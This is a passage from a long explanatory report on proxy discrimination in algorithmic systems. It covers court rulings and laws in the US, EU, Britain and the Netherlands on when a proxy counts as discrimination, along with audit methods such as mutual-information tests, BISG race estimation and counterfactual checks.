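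| Uber, United States | Partly measured, through where drivers lived | Speed, place and experience, measured | Known pay formula | Hourly pay, measured |
| Asian platform | Assumed | Hours worked, measured | Priority, inferred from hours | Orders and pay, measured |
| Uber, Britain | Not studied | Trips and waiting, measured | Not fully disclosed | Pay, measured |

The constraint on people's choices is usually the part with the least evidence, because a company records what people did and seldom what else they could have done. A woman who never drives in the evening may dislike evening work, have children to look after or feel unsafe, and the trip records would look the same in all three cases.

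The algorithm can also change the behaviour it uses as input. Suppose a driver on the Asian platform can't work evenings because of childcare. She collects fewer points, gets fewer orders at midday and earns less per hour, so she cuts her midday hours too. A researcher who looked at her records a few months later would see someone who chose to work very little, although the priority rule was part of the reason.

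Chen, Luo and Yuan partly addressed this problem by using changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' home cities, which could affect how much they worked without directly affecting their pay. This strengthens the case that longer hours led to higher hourly pay, but it can't explain why women were less likely to work the favoured hours.

Statistical adjustment can hide the gap that the priority rule creates between men and women. The rule works through schedules, so comparing only men and women with the same work schedules would remove most of the gap. The adjusted figure would show whether the platform treats men and women with identical schedules alike, but it wouldn't measure any disadvantage to people who can't work the schedules it rewards.

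Operating records also miss people who leave. According to *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, people who miss a visit can be up to 70% less likely than others to come back in the following year and a half, and drivers who can't earn enough may leave a platform. If the people with the tightest constraints leave first, a gap between groups can shrink in the records while the system is still driving those people away. A platform could test for this by switching off its priority rule for a random sample of new drivers and comparing how many stayed and what hours they worked with the results for other new drivers, but outside researchers can't run that test.

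## Rulings and laws: when a proxy counts as discrimination

Courts and regulators have to decide when to treat a company that used a proxy variable as if it had used race or sex itself. They disagree, as do legal scholars and philosophers, about how the proxy must be connected to the protected group. Some think a correlation is enough. Others require that the proxy be useful because of its link to the group, that past discrimination explain the link, or that someone chose the proxy deliberately.

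### What makes a signal a proxy

Likes, purchases and wrist movements all correlate with sex, so nearly every signal in a personalised system would meet a test based on correlation alone. The law usually deals with cases involving such correlations as indirect discrimination.

Prince and Schwarcz's narrower test counts a signal as a proxy only if it is useful because of its link to the protected group. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) illustrates this with a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information. The insurer's model uses customers' membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because it indicates the disease, so it is a proxy for genetic information.

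Surprisingly, the same test can imply that a zip code is not a proxy for race in redlining, as Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz. Suppose a bank's model learns, without anyone intending it, that people in certain zip codes repay less often. Because zip codes also reflect wealth and income, they would still help predict repayment if the bank took race into account.

Whether a signal counts as a proxy depends largely on whether its link to the protected characteristic must explain all of its predictive value or only most of it. In the earlier regression example, the minority's larger share of applicants in a district accounted for two of the three points that the model added for living there. The district would therefore be a proxy under the second standard but not the first.

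The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues instead that a signal is a proxy if past discrimination against the group began the chain of causes that explains why the signal picks out the people it does. Zip codes in a city with a history of redlining would qualify, but the Facebook support group probably wouldn't, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet each other even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

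Under US constitutional law, using a proxy counts as discrimination only if the discrimination is intended. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. Nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, machine learning would almost never involve proxy discrimination, since developers rarely tell a model to look for stand-ins for race or sex.

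Hellman thinks all these accounts describe ways people use the word "proxy", so we can't settle which is correct from examples alone. She suggests asking what the label is for. Calling a signal a proxy in the legally relevant sense means saying that we should treat a decision based on it as if it were based on the protected characteristic. Whether we should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some characteristics.

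Her example for the first question is an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring but unconsciously underrates a Black applicant. Jack hasn't discriminated by race if discrimination depends on the reasons he has in mind, but he has if it depends on what caused his decision. On the first view, there are hardly any proxies in algorithms, because a model has no reasons of its own. The second view is compatible with all the accounts above.

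Hellman takes the second view, arguing that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a signal is a proxy if using it conveys much the same message as using race or sex itself. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, conveys such a message. Zip codes are a less clear case, but their association with redlining makes them a plausible proxy for race. A university's preference for students whose parents didn't go to college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students.

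Hellman's approach is hard to apply to personalised systems. A pattern across 200 clicks may identify women more accurately than attendance at Wellesley does, but it has no public meaning and so conveys no message about women. The approach therefore seems to exclude many of the complex proxies that machine learning is best at finding.

### Direct discrimination by proxy in EU law

In EU law, whether a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination can decide the case, because a company can generally justify only indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition system makes more errors with some groups. If the discrimination is indirect, the company can argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe, an argument that generally fails if the discrimination is direct. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that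 insurers can't use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithmic proxies amount to direct discrimination, even if nobody intended it. To qualify, a proxy must have an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic and must have significantly influenced the worse treatment.

The Court of Justice has found pregnancy so closely linked to sex that treating someone worse because of it is direct sex discrimination. It has reasoned similarly about marriage and sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples can't marry, so a credit scoring system that gave married people higher scores there would discriminate directly on the basis of sexual orientation.

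British courts ask whether everyone a rule disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The only people this disadvantaged were men aged 60 to 64, so it was direct discrimination, even though most men were unaffected.

The Court of Justice has accepted that using a proxy can be direct discrimination even without the exact correspondence that the British test requires. In a case about religious dress, it held that banning all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, but that banning only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require head coverings. Under the British test, the narrower ban wouldn't count as direct discrimination, because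 it would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

The second condition excludes characteristics that are only part of the background. A British woman lost her job after her relationship with her manager ended, and argued that this wouldn't have happened if she had been a man. Her claim failed because the reason for the dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship.

Weerts and colleagues applied their approach to the Adult census data and concluded that the categories "husband" and "wife" were almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. The case was weaker for being from Laos. Everyone from Laos in the data was recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there were only 23 of them, and the Court of Justice has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

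Few signals in personalised systems would meet this standard. A rule based on postcode or evening chronotype would affect many people outside any one protected group. It is less clear whether combinations of signals would meet the standard, because courts have not decided how complex a combination they will accept. The wristband model would be a difficult case. Its predictions of sex are nearly perfect, but a British court could point to the few men it classed as women, and a claimant might struggle to show that her movements would have been different but for her sex.

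### Claims by people outside the group

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, suggested in 2020 that victims of targeted advertising could rely on discrimination by association, which is worse treatment because of a connection with a protected group, whether or not the person belongs to it. In the leading EU case, *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters several metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the practice affected her too.

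Wachter's proposal suits systems that sort people by assumed interests, as Facebook's former "affinity" categories did. A user who lost out because of such a label could complain without proving or disclosing her ethnicity, even if Facebook had guessed wrong. But she would still have to find out that she had missed an advert and show that the reason was connected with ethnicity.

### A dating app and Facebook's job adverts

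Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to assess its matching algorithm. The company suspected that the algorithm disadvantaged users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background because it learned from whom other users liked. In September 2023 the Institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze could and must prevent the discrimination. The case rested largely on the company's own account rather than an outside test. It matters mainly because a platform may be responsible for passing on its users' preferences, even if it has none of its own.

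In February 2025, in a case about Facebook job adverts, the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had brought the complaints, and the evidence included the Global Witness tests described earlier.

The complainants didn't have to identify the signal responsible. Under EU equality law, once complainants present facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to show that none occurred. This rule helps people who can see only a platform's results. Uncertainty about the signal may explain why the finding was of indirect discrimination. The discrimination might have been direct if Facebook's system had used people's stated sex, but the tests couldn't show whether it had.

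France's Défenseur des droits, an official who investigates discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. The official described Facebook's delivery of job adverts as indirect discrimination by sex, recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report back. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

Neither body can fine Meta or order it to change its algorithm, although complainants can use the decisions in court. Meta has pointed to its limits on how advertisers target job adverts, but these limits don't address complaints about how adverts are delivered. In the United States, Meta agreed to change its advert delivery in a 2022 settlement.

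### Age-targeted adverts in California

The main Californian cases concern the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans arbitrary discrimination by businesses. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2023), a 48-year-old woman without life insurance alleged that Facebook had kept insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. One life insurance advert went only to people aged 25 to 45, and another only to men aged 30 to 64.

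Facebook made advertisers choose an age range and sex for their audience. The default was everyone aged 18 and over, but Facebook's training materials encouraged advertisers to narrow it. The complaint also alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and sex, whatever the advertiser chose. The trial court dismissed the claims because it considered the tools neutral. It also held that Facebook was immune under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

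The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It accepted that the Unruh Act covers intentional discrimination and not neutral practices that have unequal effects, but it held that designing tools that explicitly sort people by age and sex could be intentional discrimination. The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not find that Facebook had discriminated. California's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Techdirt's *Another California Court Has Now Broken Media Advertising* (2026).

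The claim succeeded at this stage because Facebook allegedly used age and sex openly. A platform that stopped using both but selected the same audiences from Likes and browsing data could argue that its practice was neutral, with unequal effects. The Unruh Act may therefore give companies a reason to adopt fairness through unawareness, even where redundant encoding makes it ineffective.

A similar case against Google, *Haynie v. Google*, concerns insurance and banking adverts that advertisers aimed at younger people. MediaPost's *Ad Industry Backs Google In Fight Over Age-Based Targeting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs are two users over 60. On June 11, 2026, a trial judge allowed the case to proceed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law firm that supports Google, reports that the judge accepted that businesses may sometimes charge age groups different prices,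 but thought advertising was different. The judge also rejected Google's Section 230 defence at this stage, partly because Google knew its tools could be used unlawfully and had restricted them for housing, jobs and some financial products.

The Washington Legal Foundation argues that this punishes Google for policing itself. It also distinguishes the Facebook case, in which advertisers had to select an age range and Facebook, unlike Google, didn't argue that public policy justified its system.

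Business groups worry about the cost because the Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calculates in its *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) that a class of 1,000 people with one violation each would be owed at least $4 million. It argues that businesses would respond by advertising less, so older people would have less information about products meant for them, such as shingles vaccines. The insurer Lemonade already faces a similar class action.

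The Chamber cites a study in which display adverts became 65% less effective after European privacy rules restricted the data advertisers could use to choose audiences. But those rules limited far more than age, so the figure probably overstates what advertisers would lose if they lost only age targeting. The shingles example is easier to defend than the adverts in the lawsuit because doctors recommend the vaccine by age, whereas a 65-year-old can use many of the same bank accounts and insurance policies as a 40-year-old.

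The Interactive Advertising Bureau and Network Advertising Initiative's *Application for Permission to File Brief* (2026) recommends, on privacy grounds, aiming health adverts by broad attributes such as age, so that advertisers don't need sensitive health data. In effect, this uses age, a protected characteristic, as a proxy for health. The same industry guidance requires consent before advertisers use race or ethnicity in this way.

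Techdirt objects that choosing an audience is part of free speech and that adverts are not themselves the goods and services the Act covers. It adds that California has also passed laws requiring platforms to withhold some content from users because of their age. The appeal court had not yet decided whether to take Google's case when these groups wrote to it in mid-August 2026.

California courts have also considered age as a stand-in for income. Tinder, a dating app, charged users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its premium service, and younger users $9.99 or $14.99, according to the complaint quoted by California Courts. In *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.*, as summarised by Justia, the appeal court held that the alleged pricing was unlawful because it relied on an arbitrary generalisation about older users' incomes. An earlier court had allowed a health club to offer discounts to people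 under 30, so age-based prices are not always unlawful.

### Laws that name proxies

Some recent rules mention proxies explicitly but define them differently. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also bans them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Employers can still use a proxy if it doesn't lead to unlawful discrimination, and evidence that they tested for bias can help their defence.

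In a July 2025 memorandum, the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, warned organisations that receive federal money against designing or applying neutral criteria with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics" (quoted in Hellman). The examples include geographic targeting and "lived experience".

| Rule | What can be a proxy | Role of intention |
|---|---|---|
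| Illinois employment law | Zip codes | Not specified |
| California employment rules | Any closely correlated characteristic | Not needed for claims based on effects |
| Attorney General's memorandum | Any neutral criterion | Required, whether the aim is to help or harm a group |

Suppose an employer's model uses zip codes because they predict how long people stay in a job, and this leads it to reject more Black applicants. The employer could be liable in Illinois or California even if it didn't intend this effect. Under the memorandum, the zip codes would be an unlawful proxy only if the employer had chosen them to affect a racial group. But the memorandum would cover a university that gave preference to applicants from poor districts in order to admit more Black students, although on Hellman's view that preference might not be a proxy. The memorandum is guidance, and whether a university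 may use neutral criteria to increase racial diversity remains disputed.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, focused on results. It required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases less priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. The consumer finance rule described earlier did the same for credit. Employment law is harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. State claims also remain available. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a federal judge let job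 applicants pursue California claims against Workday, which sells AI hiring tools, because the company has its headquarters in the state.

A company needs data on protected characteristics to check its own system for bias. Under EU privacy law, ethnicity, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data with extra protection, which makes them harder to use than sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, use special categories to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

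### Shift workers and people on low incomes

European scholars point out that algorithms can disadvantage groups that the law doesn't protect. EU equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not working hours or poverty. For age and disability, they mostly apply only to employment, so an older user of a sleep app would usually have to rely on national law. Some countries protect more characteristics. French law, for example, bans discrimination based on vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation.

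Elsewhere, a night worker has to show that a rule particularly disadvantages a protected group. In the American survey that Wong and colleagues analysed, men were considerably more likely than women to work overnight, so a prompt that was useless to night workers would disadvantage more men than women. The gap between Black and white workers was much smaller, and a court might not consider it large enough.

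A small difference in how a rule affects two groups can be enough to establish indirect discrimination when there is an obvious explanation for it. In *London Underground v Edwards* (1998), a single mother who drove trains couldn't work a new shift rota because of childcare. All 2,023 male drivers could comply, as could 20 of the 21 women. The English Court of Appeal still upheld a finding of indirect sex discrimination, partly because women are more likely than men to be raising children alone. A company's records of who accepted which shifts would not have shown that reason.

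Under California's employment rules, software that screens or ranks applicants by when they can work may discriminate by religion, disability or medical condition. If it does, the employer must show a business need and give applicants a way to ask for an adjustment.

People on low incomes have less protection in California. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), the state's Supreme Court allowed a landlord to require that tenants earn three times the rent. It held that the Unruh Act didn't cover economic status, and that an unequal effect on women didn't violate the Act without intentional discrimination. Tinder might therefore have had a stronger legal defence if it had based its prices on users' actual incomes instead of their ages, even if older users had still paid more on average.

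## Audit methods: finding proxies and measuring gaps

A company that wants to find proxies in its own system usually starts with the inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, about how American lenders do this. Lenders look for inputs that are protected characteristics or obvious stand-ins for them, then check whether any others are highly correlated with race or sex. They often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Models can't use a red variable, a yellow one needs more analysis, and a green one has a clear and defensible link to creditworthiness. Several interviewees complained that regulators gave them no precise guidance on testing.

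### Testing one signal at a time

Correlation measures how closely the relationship between two things follows a straight line, so it can miss a proxy. Suppose most members of a group go to bed at about 11pm, and everyone else goes to bed either much earlier or much later, in equal numbers. The correlation between bedtime and membership is about zero, but an 11pm bedtime is strong evidence of membership.

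Mutual information can pick up patterns of any shape. It measures how much knowing the signal $X$ reduces uncertainty about the group $Z$:

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} P(x,z)\log\frac{P(x,z)}{P(x)P(z)}$$

Mutual information is an average over everyone, so a rare value adds little to the total however revealing it is. A value that makes membership of a group less likely also adds to the total. In the Adult census data, Sharma found that coming from the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than coming from China, India or Vietnam did.

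Sharma also compared these measures on artificial data, in which the group made up 20% of records. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each signal.

| Artificial signal | Highest share of members in any region | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the signal | 95% | 0.65 | 0.315 | 0.97 |
| One range is revealing | 91% | 0.02 | 0.147 | 0.52 |
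| One rare value is revealing | 92% | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.51 |

For the first two signals, each region contains a tenth of the records. In the second row, the most revealing region contains about 45% of the group, yet the correlation is almost zero.

Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, therefore proposes looking only at the most revealing region. The test flags a signal if the group's share of any region reaches

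$$T = \frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp},$$

where $p$ is the group's base rate (its share of all records) and $B$ is the required strength of evidence, expressed as a Bayes factor. With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that is half the population, 83% for one that is a fifth and about 37% for one that is 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder on small groups. It would require a Bayes factor of 614 for the 3% group, so an auditor would rarely find a proxy for it.

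The auditor must also choose the size of the regions. If each region contains only one person, some region will always be 100% members. Regions that are too large can hide a small pocket of members. Chance also inflates the highest share, so Sharma suggests comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of that share.

The choice of $B$ can determine whether a signal counts as a proxy. In Californian census data, people who described their race as "some other race" made up 11.7% of records but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Education is therefore a proxy at $B = 3$, where the threshold is 28%, but not at $B = 19$, where it is 72%. Sharma suggests that lenders could set $B$ based on signals they already accept, such as credit scores, but this would build their existing practice into the standard. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the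 methods. A lender would generally prefer a high $B$ because it flags fewer signals.

A signal can also pass this test and produce a large gap. In the earlier insurance example, very high neuroticism scores were twice as common among women as among men, so women saw the advert twice as often. The Bayes factor was only 2, which passes at either level.

### Testing signals together

Testing one signal at a time also misses proxies that combine several signals. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the protected characteristic from several inputs at once. They recommend using the same type of model as the deployed system, because a linear model might miss a combination that a system built from decision trees would find. The auditor should score the predictions on people left out of the training data.

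Overall accuracy is another average, and the Alipay study showed that a mediocre model can make very confident predictions about some people. An auditor could account for this by sorting people into ten bands by predicted probability and applying Sharma's threshold to the top band.

Some data are hard to interpret without outside information. Weerts and colleagues note that advertising beacons can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is precise enough to distinguish the men's toilets from the women's. An auditor who saw only the coordinates might not realise that they could indicate the user's gender.

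Searching through many signals produces false alarms. Testing 200 signals against ten groups takes 2,000 tests, and about 100 would come out positive by chance at the usual 5% significance level even if none of the signals were proxies. The auditor should check anything the search finds on fresh data.

### Checking whether the model uses a proxy

An auditor with access to a model can test whether it uses a signal by changing that signal for one person, keeping everything else fixed and seeing whether the output changes. In a sleep app, the auditor might switch a user from evening type to morning type and compare the messages. The auditor then has to judge whether any difference in the messages leaves the user better or worse off.

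Changing one input at a time can miss indirect effects. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that relies heavily on years of programming experience and hardly at all on an applicant's degree subject. Changing only the subject barely affects the score. But students of software engineering start programming earlier, so a software engineering graduate who had taken a different subject would also have had less experience. Kilbertus and colleagues' causal test would count that effect, but it requires the auditor to know how the subject affects experience.

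Complex proxies are harder to change. An auditor can delete the word "women's" from a CV and score it again, but there is no obvious way to remove a pattern spread across 200 clicks. Outsiders who can't query the model have to rely on methods such as paired adverts, which can reveal a gap but not the signal behind it.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* instead starts from a decision about one person. The method removes facts about the person one at a time, and puts a fact back if anyone who shared only the remaining facts could get a different decision. The facts left at the end form the explanation, and the method then checks whether they fit only members of one group.

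In the paper's example, a credit model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation is that he is older than the median applicant, has an unusual level of savings, wants a short loan, is buying a car and is single. The dataset contains no single women borrowing to buy a car, so the explanation applies only to men. The paper counts this as proxy discrimination but still judges the decision fair, because a woman with the same age, savings and loan length who wasn't single would also get a good rating.

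This gives an applicant a more useful answer than an average across thousands of people. But the example uses ten yes-or-no facts and a very simple neural network. It also treats a gap in one dataset as a fact about the world, so one woman with a car loan would overturn the result.

### Estimating race with BISG

American non-mortgage lenders, including car lenders, generally may not collect customers' demographic information, according to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The agency therefore used BISG to estimate customers' race. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that the agency relied on such estimates to detect racial disparities in car lending in 2013.

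BISG calculates the probability that a person belongs to racial group $j$ as

$$\frac{a_j\,b_j}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k},$$

where $a_j$ is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to group $j$, $b_j$ is the share of that group's members who live in the person's area, and the sum covers every group.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a zip code is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that someone there with this surname is Black is

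$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.0003}{0.4 \times 0.0003 + 0.6 \times 0.0001} = 67\%.$$

If the two zip code figures were the other way round, the probability would be 18%.

The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. That often isn't true, since relatives may share a surname and live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposed improvement that uses state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

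An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. The first is to give each person a single label. Imana and colleagues report that Meta's advert system does this with a 50% cut-off, and they warn that ignoring the errors may understate gaps. The second is to count each person partly in every group, so that someone with a 67% probability of being Black counts as 0.67 of a person in the Black average. LinkedIn uses this second method, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*.

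### How mistaken labels change the gap

Both methods can give the wrong answer even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a lender's applicants come equally from two areas. Area 1 is 90% Black and 10% white, and area 2 is the reverse. The lender approves 62% of applicants in area 1 and 78% in area 2. The auditor knows only where applicants live.

Labelling everyone in area 1 as Black and everyone in area 2 as white gives a gap of 16 percentage points. Weighting by probability gives 12.8. But the same approval rates could arise in different ways:

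- If the lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants wherever they live, the true gap is 20 points, and both methods understate it.
- If approval depends only on the area, the true gap is 12.8 points. Weighting is then exactly right, and labelling overstates the gap.

Without further assumptions, the true gap could be anything from 4 points in favour of Black applicants to 36 points against them. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from missing information rather than sampling error.

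Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested race labelling on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They used a version of BISG that also uses first names, and labelled each voter with the most likely race. Of the voters who had reported being Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white.

The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters.

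| Group | Reported race | Estimated race | Estimated race, effect of mixing groups alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.68 |
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.71 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $2.52 |

The last column shows what would happen if everyone paid the average for their reported race. White people mislabelled as Black or Hispanic would then pull those groups' averages towards the white average, and every gap would shrink. But white people who lived in mostly Black areas were more likely to be mislabelled as Black, and they paid the premiums charged there, which pushed the measured Black-white gap above its true value.

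Premiums in this dataset depended only on zip code, age and sex, so the dataset resembles the second case in the lending example. Audits of real prices, which also depend on driving records and credit, could be wrong in the opposite direction. Xin and colleagues report that earlier studies of lending found both overestimates and underestimates.

Researchers have tried two main ways round this problem. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), whose work Xin and colleagues summarise, calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data, as in the lending example. A newer method, BIRDiE, gives a single corrected estimate but assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. That assumption might fail if, for example, a landlord reacted to how foreign a surname sounded.

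Estimated labels also affect the search for proxies. Sharma gives an example in which the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members. A region that is 95% members then appears to be 86% members, so the auditor has to lower the threshold. This correction doesn't work when the signal under test is an input to the estimate. For example, an auditor can't fairly test whether zip codes reveal race by using BISG, because BISG uses location to estimate race.

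### Auditing a trait-based prompt

An audit of an app that tailors prompts to a trait should examine each step from measuring the trait to the benefit users get from the prompt. In the earlier 7 a.m. exercise example, more of group B's morning types were working or travelling when the prompt arrived. The table assumes that 30% of the people prompted in each group would have been active anyway.

| Check | Group A | Group B | B as a share of A |
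|---|---|---|---|
| Trait: morning types per 1,000 users | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Offers: prompts sent | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Timing | 7 a.m. | 7 a.m. | Same |
| Ability to act: free when prompted | 400 | 250 | 63% |
| Uptake: active after the prompt | 230 | 200 | 87% |
| Benefit: active because of the prompt | 80 | 50 | 63% |

American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. By that standard, this app would get a perfect score on offers and would also pass on uptake. The problem appears only when auditors measure benefit and ability to act.

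The app may measure the trait less accurately in one group than in another, so comparing the trait between groups isn't enough. To check this, the auditor could give a sample of users a chronotype questionnaire, using the version for shift workers where appropriate, and compare the answers with the app's labels.

Auditors usually have to ask people whether they are able to act on a prompt, since an app rarely knows who is free. To measure benefit, they need an experiment in which the app withholds some prompts at random, as HeartSteps did. In this example, the experiment would find a benefit of 16 percentage points for A's morning types and 10 for B's.

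The auditor should then repeat the comparison among people with similar work schedules. Here, people who are free at 7 a.m. gain 20 points in both groups, and people who aren't free gain nothing in either. The gap disappears, which suggests that the timing causes it and that letting users choose the time could help. The groups still benefit unequally overall, so the audit should report both comparisons. If a gap remained among people with the same schedule, the auditor would need to look for another cause, such as childcare or errors in the trait score.

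Auditors need a range as well as an estimate for small groups. Suppose the experiment includes 200 morning types from group B, half of whom get the prompt. The estimated benefit of 10 points would have a 95% interval from about −3 to 23, which includes both no benefit and a larger benefit than group A's. Auditors who found "no significant difference" in a sample this small would have learned very little.

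Two methods used in LinkedIn's audits can make a gap harder to find. In a test of a system that ranks members, Osoba and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, which increases statistical power but could hide a problem affecting only one of them. LinkedIn also counts a disparity as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two independent and equally precise estimates, this requires a gap about 40% larger than the usual test does. The audits found low bias in both systems, but a rule that counted smaller gaps as significant might have led to a different conclusion.

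Finally, the auditor should repeat every check after the system has learned from its users. If the exercise app stops prompting people who never respond, group A will get 400 prompts and group B 250. The check on offers will then fail as well, although the benefit to each group hasn't changed.

Audit results can also shift by chance when a company retrains a model. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends measuring how much the results vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Without this baseline, an auditor might mistake ordinary variation for a change in how the system treats a group.

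### Whether to collect group data

The strongest objection to these audits is that they create sensitive records. An employee could misuse a list of users' races, a hacker could steal it, or the company could later use it to target adverts. Removing names offers limited protection. *Misinterpretation, privacy and data protection challenges* (Rocher, 2022) describes how journalists identified German politicians in supposedly anonymous browsing records from 3 million people.

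Estimating group membership isn't necessarily more private than asking people directly. Rocher points out that the UK's data protection regulator can treat an inferred ethnicity as sensitive data even if the inference is uncertain. Estimates can also fail completely for some people. A method that infers gender from first names might be 98% accurate overall but wrong for every non-binary person.

LinkedIn tries to limit the risk by giving one team the race estimates and another the results of the system under test. Encryption lets the teams match their records and calculate group averages without either team seeing a member's identity, race estimate and results together. Software then deletes the individual records. About 6% of American members have told LinkedIn their race, and LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of those answers to protect those members.

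Privacy measures can also make outside scrutiny harder. Imana and colleagues criticise Meta for this reason, because it adds random noise to its measurements. They also question the privacy benefit, since BISG is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can calculate the estimate.

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score only because they knew the patients' race. A company without data on group membership can't find a gap like this, and neither can its customers, who see only their own results.

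Lenders often deal with the conflict by letting only a separate team see group data. Black and colleagues heard that developers might be told to change a model without learning what the test had found, so they had to guess at a solution. One engineer said most lenders tested only for race and sex because that satisfied regulators. A lawyer said that testing when the law doesn't require it could increase a company's legal risk. The consumer finance agency's decision to drop disparate impact from its credit rules may therefore discourage testing as well as lawsuits.

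For most apps, a voluntary survey of a random sample of users is probably the best compromise. It avoids guessing anyone's race and creates no sensitive records for most users. The people who answer may not be typical, though. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this in its own survey, it got the direction of the bias right but couldn't reliably estimate its size. A company could reduce this bias by paying people to take part, and a trusted outside body could hold the answers and return only group averages.

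An app can ask all its users about their working hours, which are less sensitive than protected characteristics and would help it time its prompts better. It would still need the survey to find out whether the people it serves badly are disproportionately from one protected group.

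## Mitigation tests: what narrows the gaps and at what cost

A company that finds a gap between groups can remove the data behind it, alter its model, change who receives the model's outputs, or redesign what it offers. Researchers have tested some of these methods only on whether they hide group membership from a model, and a method can do that well without helping anyone see a job advert or get a more useful prompt.

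### Removing protected attributes

Facebook tried removal in 2019, when it settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group. Search Engine Journal reported that Facebook stopped advertisers from choosing audiences for housing, employment and credit adverts by age, gender, ZIP code or "multicultural affinity". For these adverts, it also replaced Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on a list, such as an advertiser's past customers. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, left protected attributes out of the comparison.

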